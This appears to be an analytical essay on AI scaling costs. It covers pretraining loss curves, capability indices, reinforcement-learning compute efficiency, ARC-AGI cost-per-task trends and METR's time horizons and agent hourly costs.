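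A smaller leap from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 was also unsurprising in itself. GPT-4 used about 70 times as much compute as GPT-3. Pachocki's essay gives no compute figures, but suppose that GPT-4.5 used ten times as much as GPT-4. If compute grows as the 5.6th power of one over the reducible loss, as in the refit of DeepMind's law, the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 removes 53% of the reducible loss. The step to GPT-4.5 removes 34% of the remainder, or 16% of the original amount. The second fall in loss would therefore be less than a third of the first, even on a curve with no bend.

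OpenAI's figures allow a stricter test. A later model reached 0.76, so the floor must be lower. Under the same assumptions, a tenfold increase in compute should have reduced the loss from 0.91 to 0.86 or lower, but GPT-4.5 only reached 0.876. That improvement corresponds to at most about four times the compute. If GPT-4.5 really used ten times as much, it fell short of the scaling law's prediction as well as press expectations.

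This shortfall is weak evidence for a hidden term. The exponent comes from web text and may differ for code, and the change of tokenizer may hide part of the gain. The shortfall also comes from a single run, at a time when OpenAI was apparently having trouble with pretraining. The loss has since fallen from 0.876 to 0.76, about four times the difference between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. If there is a wall, it wasn't where people thought they saw it in 2024. This doesn't affect the milder claim that each improvement in loss takes a great deal of compute.

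### Anthropic's curve and its compute

Anthropic's reply came from Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit on development. His graph shows loss falling from Claude 1 to Anthropic's latest internal models, and the lowest point is for the most capable system the company uses internally. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, explains that only the shapes of the two companies' curves can be compared, because Anthropic measures loss on its own data and in its own units.

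Anthropic disclosed that it trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations each, including some that advanced the frontier. That is less than five times GPT-4's compute and less than a fifth of Grok 4's. If methods stay fixed, a fivefold increase in compute cuts the reducible loss by only about a quarter, so most of the improvement since GPT-4 must have come from better pretraining methods and from RL. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish also credits algorithms for much of the recent progress. He believes Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, so they may have needed more compute for similar results.

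Some of the best models in the world did not require their developer to go far up the cost curve, so a steep curve need not have held progress back much in 2026. Their success is also weak evidence about the curve further up. The data-movement threshold of 2 × 10²⁸ operations is more than 200 times the training compute of most of these models, and a bend anywhere in between would not have affected them. The rest may include larger runs, which would be more informative.

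### Loss and the capability index

Kaplan's main objection is that loss misses what happens after pretraining. He compares it with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which puts the results of many benchmarks on a single scale. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes a first version based on nearly 40 of them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out the method. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a steepness s. The expected score is

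score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

A model scores 50% on a benchmark when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. On any one benchmark, each additional point of capability multiplies the odds of a correct answer by the same factor. A program fits the capabilities, difficulties and steepnesses to all the known scores. The index can compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models and tests link them. It can therefore keep rising after models reach the top score on a test, if someone makes harder tests. Its zero and unit are arbitrary, so a score of 150 doesn't mean 50% more ability than a score of 100.

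Anthropic adapted Epoch AI's software for its internal version, the AECI, which covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them Anthropic's own. AECI scores aren't directly comparable with the public ones. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
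| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 both answer without long reasoning, so comparing them comes closest here to measuring how lower loss affects scores. GPT-4.5's loss was 0.028 lower, and it scored ten points higher. From GPT-4o to o3, RL and longer reasoning added 22 points with almost no change in loss. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly identical losses, but they scored 130, 133 and 140.

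Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a lower bound on capability but no upper bound. A limit based on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3, and might push developers towards smaller base models with more RL. Researchers at Google DeepMind raised a different objection, that a low loss doesn't prove that a model's answers are accurate (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*).

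The two measures have also sped up at different times. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best ECI score began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, when OpenAI's loss was nearly flat. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* links the change to reasoning models and RL. It examined four measures, and three sped up. The exception was based on WeirdML V2, a benchmark that gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Recent RL training has not focused on such conditions.

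The pattern reversed in 2026, when OpenAI's loss broke sharply from its trend while the ECI and METR's capability index did not. On 5 December, METR researchers proposed that this happened because models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, a skill that loss doesn't measure (summarised in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026). METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a note that received less review than its usual reports.

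RL raised capability while the loss was flat, and progress on the indices hasn't yet sped up now that the loss is falling faster. RL has its own costs, which the loss curves don't measure.

### What the next fall in loss might cost

Without compute figures, we can only estimate how much compute the scaling law would require. The estimate depends almost entirely on the floor, and Pachocki acknowledges that OpenAI doesn't know where it is. The table again uses the 5.6th power and assumes fixed methods. Its last column is for a loss of 0.69, the middle of the 0.68 to 0.70 range where Pachocki expects the next transformative abilities.

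| Floor | Compute to go from 0.91 to 0.76 | Compute to go from 0.76 to 0.69 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 5 times | 2.5 times |
| 0.5 | 13 times | 6 times |
| 0.6 | 41 times | 25 times |
| 0.7 | about 1,100 times | no amount is enough |

If the floor is low, OpenAI could reach 0.69 with an ordinary increase in compute. If the floor is at 0.6, the next 0.07 would take almost as large an increase as the 0.15 before it. If it is at 0.7, no transformer could reach 0.69. All four rows fit the published losses, which therefore can't rule out either an easy next step or an impossible one. Better methods can replace some of the extra compute, which makes the losses even harder to interpret.

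### Do smaller gains in loss bring larger leaps?

Pachocki expects loss to fall more slowly as models approach the floor, but he also expects each small gain to bring a larger increase in intelligence. If he is right, the loss curve could flatten while AI progress remained rapid.

Part of the claim is arithmetic. If the loss floor is 0.68, the drop from 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 removed about a quarter of the reducible loss. A drop from 0.76 to 0.72 would be half as large but would remove half of the remaining reducible loss. If a model's mistakes are roughly proportional to its reducible loss, as in the simple account of task length above, this smaller drop would double the length of the tasks it can complete.

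Average loss can also hide important changes. Most tokens in a program are either easy to guess or a matter of taste, like the name of a variable. Suppose one token in a thousand decides whether the program works, and a better model raises the probability of choosing it correctly from 10% to 90%. The average loss falls by only 0.002, even though the model now usually gets that token right.

The evidence for the claim is weak. The mathematical results at 0.76 support it, but thezvi asks how much of the connection is causal, since everything else about the models was improving at the same time. The ECI is evidence against it. If a given fall in loss now brought larger gains than before, a fall seven times as fast should have pushed the index well above its trend, but it didn't. Perhaps RL contributed less in 2026 than in earlier years, or perhaps the index doesn't measure the abilities that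 improved most, such as research mathematics.

A fair test would give a series of base models the same RL and the same limit on reasoning, then measure how long a task each can complete. If the claim is right, each further fall of 0.01 in loss should add more to that length than the last. OpenAI presumably still has the base models for this. It could also estimate the floor by training small models with one method at many budgets, testing them on the same code, and publishing the fitted value before the next large run.

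Pachocki's own forecast is harder to check, because he doesn't know which abilities will appear between 0.68 and 0.70. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which earlier losses either. If the loss levels off, the fixed-RL comparison would help separate the two explanations. Near a true floor, the last small reductions in loss should still bring large gains in ability. If ability also levels off while compute keeps growing, a bend in the cost curve becomes the more likely explanation.

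## Reinforcement learning: how much compute each gain takes

OpenAI's models improved greatly from GPT-4o to o3 while their pretraining loss hardly changed, and most of that gain came from reinforcement learning (RL) and longer reasoning. The compute RL needs for each gain follows its own curve, which the pretraining scaling laws don't describe and researchers have measured much less thoroughly. The best-known estimate of the curve's slope comes from a few charts that OpenAI published to advertise new models.

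### How a model learns from its own attempts

Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), a technical report on a reasoning model with a trillion parameters, describes the procedure in detail. For training in mathematics, science and programming, Microsoft collected more than 5 million problems with answers that software could check. Training repeats four steps:

1. The model attempts a problem 16 times. If fewer than 5% or more than 80% of the attempts succeed, the training program drops the problem.
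2. Otherwise the model continues to 128 attempts, and the program keeps the problem if between 10% and 80% of them succeed.
3. Each attempt earns a reward, mainly for a correct answer, with small adjustments such as a penalty for length.
4. The program compares each reward with the average for that problem. It then adjusts the weights to make the tokens of better attempts more likely and those of worse attempts less likely.

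Microsoft first limited attempts to 8,000 tokens, then doubled the limit repeatedly until it reached 128,000. Short attempts take less compute, and a weak model rarely benefits from long ones.

### One reward for thousands of tokens

Pretraining gives the model feedback at every token, whereas RL usually gives it one result at the end of an attempt. In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), Toby Ord estimates how much less information RL provides. For most of pretraining, each token gives the model about 3 bits of new information. A pass-or-fail result gives at most one bit, and reasoning attempts in 2025 often took more than 10,000 tokens. Pretraining therefore provided at least 30,000 times as much information per token as RL did on those attempts. For a software task that takes a million tokens, the factor is 3 million.

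The verdict carries a full bit of information only when success and failure are equally likely. At a success rate of p, it carries an average of −p·log₂(p) − (1−p)·log₂(1−p) bits, which is 0.47 at 10% and 0.08 at 1%. Microsoft's filters remove most of the problems whose verdicts carry so little information.

Something like the hidden term could arise on very long tasks. If a single error ruins the task, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 1,000-step task about once in 23,000 attempts. The compute needed for one success grows exponentially with the length of the task. Developers can avoid this by training on shorter tasks first. If that raises the success rate per step to 99.9%, the model completes 37% of the 1,000-step tasks and can learn from them directly. Compute would still grow exponentially wherever developers can't find or make tasks of intermediate difficulty.

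If each bit of information takes 30,000 times as much compute throughout training, so does every gain, but the ratio between the compute needed for one gain and the next stays the same. That ratio is higher only if the information learned per unit of compute keeps falling, which can happen as attempts get longer. If the length of attempts grows in proportion to the number of training steps, total compute grows as the square of that number, so a hundredfold increase in compute allows only ten times as many steps.

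Ord adds that some bits are more useful than others. Knowing whether a solution worked is nearly always useful, while many of the bits in pretraining cover things like the exact wording of hasty forum comments. Partial credit could also provide more than one bit per attempt. Ord suspects that RL's low information yield mainly limits the breadth of improvement, so models get better at the tasks developers choose for RL and improve much less at everything else.

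### What Ord read from OpenAI's charts

OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024 with two charts of accuracy on the AIME, an American school mathematics competition. One plotted accuracy against RL compute and the other against inference compute, and the compute axes were logarithmic and had no numbers. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord read each compute axis as covering a factor of about 100, and a labelled version that OpenAI published later confirmed this. When OpenAI launched o3, it published another chart that covered a wider range of RL compute and used a different version of the AIME.

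| Chart | Increase in compute | AIME accuracy | Points per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1, inference | 100 times | 20% to 80% | 30 |
| o1, RL | 100 times | 33% to 66% | 16.5 |
| o1 and o3, RL | 10,000 times | 26% to 88% | 15.5 |

A tenfold increase in RL compute adds about half as many points as a tenfold increase in inference compute, so the same gain takes about twice as many tenfold increases. Going from 20% to 80% takes 100 times the inference compute, but 10,000 times the RL compute by Ord's round figure. The unrounded slopes in the table give roughly 4,000 and 7,000 times the RL compute.

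The o3 chart probably counts only the compute used for reasoning training. Epoch AI points out that the earliest version of o1 on the chart scored about 25% with a ten-thousandth of o3's compute, which would be implausible if the axis included pretraining.

Ord also compared how many tokens the models need to reach the same score. o1 needs about three times as many as o3, which had ten times as much RL, and this fits the exchange rate from the charts. On coding and science tests, o3 in turn needs about three times as many as GPT-5. That comparison is weaker support because Ord has to assume that GPT-5 had another tenfold increase in RL.

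On these charts, RL compute grows exponentially with accuracy in percentage points. Odds are a better measure because accuracy can't exceed 100%. Going from 20% to 80% accuracy multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 16. Over that range, RL compute grows as roughly the 3.3rd power of the odds, and inference compute as roughly the 1.7th. RL compute clearly grows faster than inference compute, but the trend continued from o1 to o3 without an obvious bend.

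Ord's most pessimistic figure is that a leap like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take a million times the RL compute. It draws on two earlier studies, which estimated that a hundredfold increase in training compute improves performance about as much as a thousandfold increase in inference compute. Those three tenfold increases in inference correspond to six in RL, or a factor of a million. The figure is fragile because any error in the ratio between RL and inference changes the exponent. If RL needed one and a half times as many tenfold increases as inference, instead of twice as many, the million would shrink to about 30,000.

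### Why the first increases were cheap

Early RL used so little compute that developers could multiply it without raising the total much. The table fixes pretraining compute at 1.

| RL compute | Total training compute | Increase in the total from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.09 times |
| 1 | 2 | 1.8 times |
| 10 | 11 | 5.5 times |
| 100 | 101 | 9.2 times |

This is very close to the hypothesis. RL starts as a small part of training compute, but it grows faster than the rest and eventually makes up most of the total. In 2024, better reasoning would have seemed to add almost nothing to total training compute. Ord suggests that the tenfold increase in RL compute from o1 to o3 may have raised OpenAI's total training compute by only about 10%.

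In July 2025, xAI showed a chart suggesting that it had used as much compute for Grok 4's RL as for its pretraining. Ord thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were probably not far behind. He estimated that developers had already multiplied RL compute about a millionfold while at most doubling total training compute. He expected another jump or two in reasoning from 10 or 100 times more RL, after which developers could no longer increase RL compute so much while adding so little to the total. Another millionfold increase would mean replacing each chip in xAI's data center with five data centers of the same size.

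The change also affects how often developers can increase RL compute another tenfold. OpenAI launched o3 in April 2025, seven months after announcing o1. Once RL dominates training compute, it can grow only as fast as the total. Epoch AI estimates that training compute grows fivefold a year, at which rate a tenfold increase takes about 17 months. If methods stayed the same, RL would then deliver gains less than half as fast as it did between o1 and o3.

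### ScaleRL and its ceiling

OpenAI's charts show what one company achieved, and outsiders don't know what else changed between the points. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, ran controlled experiments instead. They used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one chip running for one hour is a GPU-hour), mostly to train a model with 8 billion parameters on about 53,000 mathematics problems. They set aside 1,000 of the problems, measured the share of attempts on these that succeeded, and fitted an S-shaped curve:

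R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the starting success rate and C is the RL compute. A is the ceiling that the success rate approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half the total gain, and a larger B makes the rise steeper.

The largest run took 100,000 GPU-hours. Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first half of the run, and the second half followed the prediction closely. Their combined recipe, ScaleRL, had a ceiling of 0.61, and the four published recipes they compared it with all levelled off lower.

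| Change to the training | Effect on the ceiling | Effect on speed |
|---|---|---|
| More precise arithmetic in the last layer | Rises from 0.52 to 0.61 | |
| Newer rule for turning rewards into updates | Much higher | |
| Attempts of up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 | Higher | Slower at first |
| Larger batches | Higher | Slower at first |
| Larger model | Much higher | Beats the small model with a sixth of its RL compute |
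| Generating new attempts without waiting for each update | About the same | Much faster |
| Different ways of scaling and averaging rewards | Little change | Somewhat faster |

One set of chips generates the attempts and another updates the weights, and rounding in their arithmetic makes them compute slightly different probabilities for the same token. RL is very sensitive to this mismatch. A team that didn't know about the mismatch would have seen a smooth curve level off at 52% and could easily have concluded that RL had reached its limit.

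It isn't always clear which changes affect the ceiling. When Khatri and colleagues started from the full recipe and reversed one change at a time, most versions reached similar ceilings and differed mainly in speed. More precise arithmetic, for instance, made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model with the other improvements in place, though it still helped a larger one. Estimates of the ceiling also varied by about 0.02 between identical runs.

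In these one-at-a-time comparisons, the full recipe had a B of about 2. Far along the curve, the remaining distance to the ceiling therefore shrinks as the inverse square of compute, so halving it takes only 1.4 times as much compute. If the same formula described the o1 and o3 results, starting at zero with a ceiling of 100%, B would be about 0.3, and halving the distance would take about ten times as much compute. Scores in a fixed run rise quickly and then level off, while those of OpenAI's models rose slowly for much longer. OpenAI may have kept raising the ceiling with harder problems and longer attempts, but it hasn't published enough to tell.

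ScaleRL's ceiling applies only to a fixed model and a fixed set of problems. The runs reused the same problems, so the levelling off may come partly from a shortage of new ones.

### Replies to Ord and results from 2026

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies directly to Ord. It accepts that, on tasks a model can already solve, scaling inference often takes less compute than scaling RL for the same improvement, but objects that Ord estimates slopes from a handful of data points and that better methods can change them. For example, ScaleRL's slope is more than twice that of GRPO, a widely used method from DeepSeek. OpenAI also had little reason to make RL efficient when it was a tiny part of the budget, and developers have since built better and more varied training tasks.

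Epoch AI also objects that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year, so long reasoning may not stay expensive. It agrees with Ord that RL helps largely by making longer outputs useful, which users then pay for. But it notes that RL also lets models do tasks they couldn't do before with any amount of inference. Ord's comparison of RL with inference therefore applies only to tasks that models can do by scaling either one.

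In 2026, developers reported steady gains from RL. In Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), success on the training problems rises linearly with the logarithm of the number of RL steps, and accuracy on unseen tasks also improves smoothly. Microsoft AI reports the same pattern over thousands of steps, and its model reached 97.0% on the 2025 AIME.

These charts are only a rough guide to how much compute each gain takes. Both companies count training steps, which take more compute as attempts get longer, so the gains would look slower if plotted against compute. When Microsoft's training collapsed, the team trained a fresh copy of the model on the successful attempts so far and continued from there. It used the same technique to move to newer base models. Microsoft's chart therefore includes gains from better pretraining and better methods.

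Better pretraining may make RL more productive. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained language models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on chess games and then used RL on chess puzzles. Pretraining loss was a good predictor of performance after a given amount of RL, and the slope of the RL curve rose roughly in proportion to the number of pretraining tokens. If this also holds for general models, RL slopes should be steeper for the base models of 2026, which have lower pretraining losses, than for the 2024 base models behind the slopes Ord measured.

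How developers divide the compute also affects how much each gain takes. The *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) reports that the best number of attempts per problem rises with the compute budget and then levels off, so a developer who keeps adding attempts will eventually waste compute.

Anthropic's figures suggest that better methods have reduced the need for RL compute. If xAI's chart is accurate, Grok 4's RL took about 2.5 × 10²⁶ operations, half of its total. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models stayed below 10²⁶ operations, so if that count includes RL, they used less than half as much RL compute as Grok 4. These figures don't refute Ord's forecast, which concerned gains from scale alone and allowed for another jump or two.

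### A ceiling, a steep slope or neither

Overall, the compute needed for further gains from RL seems to rise steeply. Each run also has a performance ceiling, which developers can raise. The evidence for a permanent ceiling is weak, partly because a curve that will level off can look just like one that won't.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this with a 14-billion-parameter model in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*. They trained one copy on mathematics and another on mathematics plus some programming, then fitted each run's results with both an S-curve and a straight line against the logarithm of compute. Both fitted almost perfectly. When they extended the runs to nearly twice the compute, the mathematics run stayed closer to the straight line, while the mixed run levelled off as the S-curve predicted, even on mathematics tests. They also proved, for a simplified model of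 RL, that both formulas approximate the same learning process over a limited range.

A lasting ceiling is more plausible if RL only makes a model choose better among strategies it already has. The base model would then set the limit, and raising that limit would take more pretraining. Cheng and colleagues tested this by giving models 1,024 attempts at each problem. On most of the mathematics tests, the RL-trained model solved more problems than the base model on the first attempt but fewer within 1,024, so it had apparently lost some rarely used strategies. On BoxNet, a planning task that the base model almost never solved in a single attempt, RL raised the share solved within 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%. But this gain doesn't prove that the model learned a new strategy, since RL can also make a very rare one common enough to appear.

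RL outside language models shows that long, regular improvement is possible. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) trained agents from scratch on two video games and rated them on the Elo scale used in chess. Each tenfold increase in compute added 241 points in one game and 224 in the other, which multiplies the odds of outscoring a given rival by about four. The compute needed therefore grows more slowly than the square of those odds. Their fitted curves predicted performance with up to 100 times more compute. But they doubt that every environment has such a scaling law, because in one of the games the best model size fell for a while as compute rose.

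Nothing comparable exists for language models. Khatri et al. and Cheng et al. checked their predictions at no more than about three times the compute used for fitting, while Ord's forecast concerns increases of a thousandfold or more. A better test would keep the base model fixed, supply new problems throughout, and continue to at least 100 times the compute used for fitting. If several good training recipes then levelled off at the same success rate, the base model would be the likely cause.

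## The cost per task on ARC-AGI and on long software tasks

RL encourages long reasoning, which costs money every time a model is used, so a steep term in that cost would do more harm than a steep term in the cost of training. ARC Prize has published enough prices to look for such a term in visual puzzles, and METR has done the same for software tasks.

### The puzzles and their cost charts

The AI researcher François Chollet released ARC-AGI in 2019 to test whether a system can work out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples. Each puzzle has about three to five pairs of small coloured grids, and a single rule, such as reflecting shapes across a red line, turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The solver must then apply the rule to a new grid and has two attempts to get every cell right.

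*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026) describes three versions of ARC-AGI. Most puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 take one or two steps of reasoning. ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, keeps the format but requires more steps, each depending on the result of the last. ARC-AGI-3, released in full in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small games whose rules and goals the player has to discover.

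People find the puzzles manageable but not trivial. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that at least two members of the public solved each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, out of the two to ten who tried it. The average person scores about 60%.

ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, plots each system's score against its cost per task on a logarithmic axis. It connects the points for a single model at different levels of reasoning effort, and its *Leaderboard* notes that these curves typically flatten as thinking time increases. The costs include answering the tasks but not training the model.

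### Straight lines on a logarithmic axis

In 2025, a forum commenter noticed that the best scores on these charts rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of cost per task. Each tenfold increase in spending added about the same number of percentage points, so cost grew exponentially with the score.

On the chart, the cheaper systems' ARC-AGI-1 results formed one line up to GPT-5 at high effort. A flatter line ran from there through Grok 4 and GPT-5 Pro to an early version of o3. On ARC-AGI-2, only the expensive models fell on a line. The commenter also pointed out that o3-mini cost 4 cents a task at low effort and o3 cost $200, 5,000 times as much.

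The commenter inferred that progress might stop, or continue only through ever more expensive models, unless researchers made a theoretical breakthrough. One candidate was "neuralese", in which a model reasons in its internal numbers instead of words. If the pattern persisted, most companies could reach the limits of transformer language models well before they developed a successor.

A bend in the cost curve would appear on this chart as a flatter stretch at high cost. But the line's most expensive point, the early o3, was also its oldest, about eight months older than GPT-5, so the line mixed the effect of spending more with the effect of older methods. Another commenter replied that the first models with a new ability may be extremely expensive even if the ability doesn't stay expensive.

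### The same charts in 2026

That reply has held up well. In the table, the scores and costs per task for the first five systems come from Vahdati and colleagues, and those for the last come from ARC Prize's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731*.

| System | Period | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | late 2025 | | 37.6% at $2.20 |
| Poetiq, using Gemini 3 Pro | late 2025 | | 54% at $30 |
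| GPT-5.2 Pro | late 2025 | 90.5% at $11.64 | 54.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | early 2026 | 93.0% at $1.88 | 68.8% |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think | early 2026 | 96% at $7.17 | 84.6% at $13.62 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | July 2026 | 89.0% at $0.02 | 61.4% at $0.04 |

On ARC-AGI-2, a straight line through the Opus 4.5 and Poetiq results rises about 14 points for each tenfold increase in cost. Extending that line to a score of 84.6% gives a cost of about $4,000 per puzzle, but Deep Think got that score a few months later for $13.62. At 4 cents per puzzle, the line gives a score of about 12%, but V4 Flash got 61.4%. On ARC-AGI-1, the price of a score near 90% fell almost 600-fold in under eight months.

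So the line shifted a long way towards lower cost, with no clear sign that it steepened. On ARC-AGI-1, Deep Think cost 3.8 times as much as Opus 4.6 and had 1.8 times the odds of a correct answer, so cost grew as a little more than the square of the odds. That compares only one pair of models, from different companies. Alberto reports in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that by July GPT-5.6 scored above 90% on both versions of the benchmark at a negligible cost per task, so the range of scores that looked so expensive in 2025 had become cheap.

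Systems built for a small budget improved too. ARC Prize's annual competition limits entrants to $50 of computing for 120 puzzles, or about 42 cents per puzzle. The winning score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 24% in 2025 to 91% in December 2026, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

The fall in cost overstates the progress to some extent. Vahdati and colleagues calculate that the cost of a high score on ARC-AGI-1 fell 390-fold in a year, from $4,500 per task for o3 to under $12 for GPT-5.2 Pro, but they attribute most of this fall to running fewer attempts in parallel. If many of o3's attempts were unnecessary, it could have reached the same score for less than $4,500 per task.

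Developers may also have moved some of the cost from use into training, which the charts don't count. A model that has practised on thousands of similar puzzles needs less reasoning to solve a new one. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* raises this possibility for ARC-AGI-3, on which Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July 2026, nearly four times the previous record. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games, Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, and did worse on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

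### When more thinking costs less

ARC-AGI-3 breaks the pattern of the earlier charts. In spring 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% at a cost of about $10,000 for the whole test, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave these results for a newer model:

| Reasoning effort | Score | Cost of the whole test |
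|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 |

At higher effort, GPT-6 Astra scored better and cost less. It thought more before each move and finished the games in fewer moves, so it needed fewer calls and fewer tokens overall.

The software around the model mattered even more. In the runs above, the model could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep. When ARC Prize used software that preserved the model's earlier reasoning between moves, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% for about $19,000. This was 37 points higher than before and cost less, though the transformer's weights were the same.

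The jump from 0.43% to 62.7% looks more sudden than the underlying change because the scoring squares a ratio. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains that the score on each level is the number of human actions divided by the number of AI actions, squared. A model that takes ten times as many actions as a person to finish a level scores 1% on it. These scores therefore can't be used to extend the lines from the earlier versions of ARC-AGI.

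### A transformer for 67 cents

*44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small puzzle-solving transformer that is not a language model. Its developer trained it from scratch in an hour and a half on one Nvidia RTX 5090, a gaming graphics card. It solved 44% of the public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles and 7% of ARC-AGI-2. The 67 cents paid for the whole run, including training and answering every puzzle.

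The model trains on the example pairs from the puzzles it will be tested on, with the answers to the test grids hidden. Each puzzle also has its own learned numbers, which help the model keep the rules apart. Without these numbers, the score falls to 24%. The score also falls to 24% if the model reads the grid as a single line of cells instead of using a position scheme suited to grids. Training on each puzzle separately cuts the score to 20%.

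The result shows that the transformer design doesn't make these puzzles inherently expensive to solve, at least up to a score of 44%. Much of the price of a language model's answer pays for a system that can also write programs and discuss law, while the small model only solves grid puzzles and benefits from a design chosen for them. The result doesn't show that a general model could be this cheap, or that the small one could reach 90%. The developer thinks the small model can reach 65%, partly because several runs together solved 55%.

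The developer also warns against comparing the 67 cents with a language model's cost per task. That cost leaves out pretraining, and the answers to the public puzzles are on the internet, so language models may have learned them. Dividing the 67 cents by the number of puzzles would also be misleading, because the developer's model learns from all of them together.

### METR's time horizon

To measure a model's time horizon, METR records how long skilled people take to do a range of software tasks, then has the model attempt the same tasks. It fits a curve for the model's success rate against human time and finds the task length at which the rate is 50%. Unlike a puzzle score, a time horizon has no maximum, because tasks can always get longer.

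METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) estimates that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows roughly tenfold a year. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

More pretraining alone can't explain growth this fast. If training compute rises as the 6.5th power of task length, as estimated earlier, tasks ten times as long would take about three million times the compute. RL, longer reasoning and better methods must therefore have produced most of the gain.

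METR's headline figures don't show what the longer reasoning costs. METR wants to measure the best a model can do, so it lets each model keep working until more spending no longer helps. The trend could therefore continue even if the agents became too expensive to use.

### What an hour of an agent's work costs

In December 2025, Toby Ord tried to find out whether this was happening. He defined an agent's hourly cost as the price of attempting a task divided by the time a person would need for it. If an agent spends $20 on a task that would take a person two hours, its hourly cost is $10, even if it finishes in five minutes.

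Ord used a chart that METR published with its GPT-5 results rather than METR's total spending on each model, because METR often kept spending long after a model had stopped improving. The chart plots the time horizon of several models against the money spent per task. Both axes are logarithmic, so points with the same hourly cost lie on a line with a slope of one. For each model, Ord marked the point with the lowest hourly cost, which he called the sweet spot. He also marked a saturation point, where 10% more spending lengthens the time horizon by only 1%.

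At their most cost-effective task lengths, the agents cost between 40 cents an hour (Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and $40 an hour (o3), compared with about $120 an hour for a human programmer. They cost far more near their limits, where Grok 4 rose to $13 an hour, and o3 reached $350 an hour on tasks of an hour and a half. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks.

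GPT-5 cost about $10 in total for a 45-minute task and $240 for a two-hour one, so a task 2.7 times as long cost about 25 times as much. Over that range, cost grew as roughly the third power of length. Ord defines the saturation point as the point where it grows as the tenth power. So within a single model, the cost of use rises more and more steeply with task length, as the hypothesis describes. The cost per success is higher, because an agent at its time horizon fails half the time. At that rate, GPT-5's two-hour tasks cost $480 per success, twice the human price.

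This bend comes at longer tasks for newer models, so it doesn't limit progress. Ord's larger worry is that models with longer horizons also had higher hourly costs, both at the sweet spot and at saturation. If that continued, agents would be able to do longer and longer tasks that nobody could afford to give them, and practical use would fall further behind METR's trend.

The evidence for this is moderate at best, as Ord says. The chart covers only a few models, and the correlation is weak. METR estimated the prices of OpenAI's reasoning models from those of o1, so the true costs may be several times lower, which would affect the most expensive points. Some curves also turn up at the end because the model didn't submit its answer until its budget had almost run out. Such a model was probably still improving while its curve looked flat, which makes the saturation point unreliable. Ord compared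 models with each other but didn't plot hourly cost against release date, so he didn't measure how fast that cost was rising.

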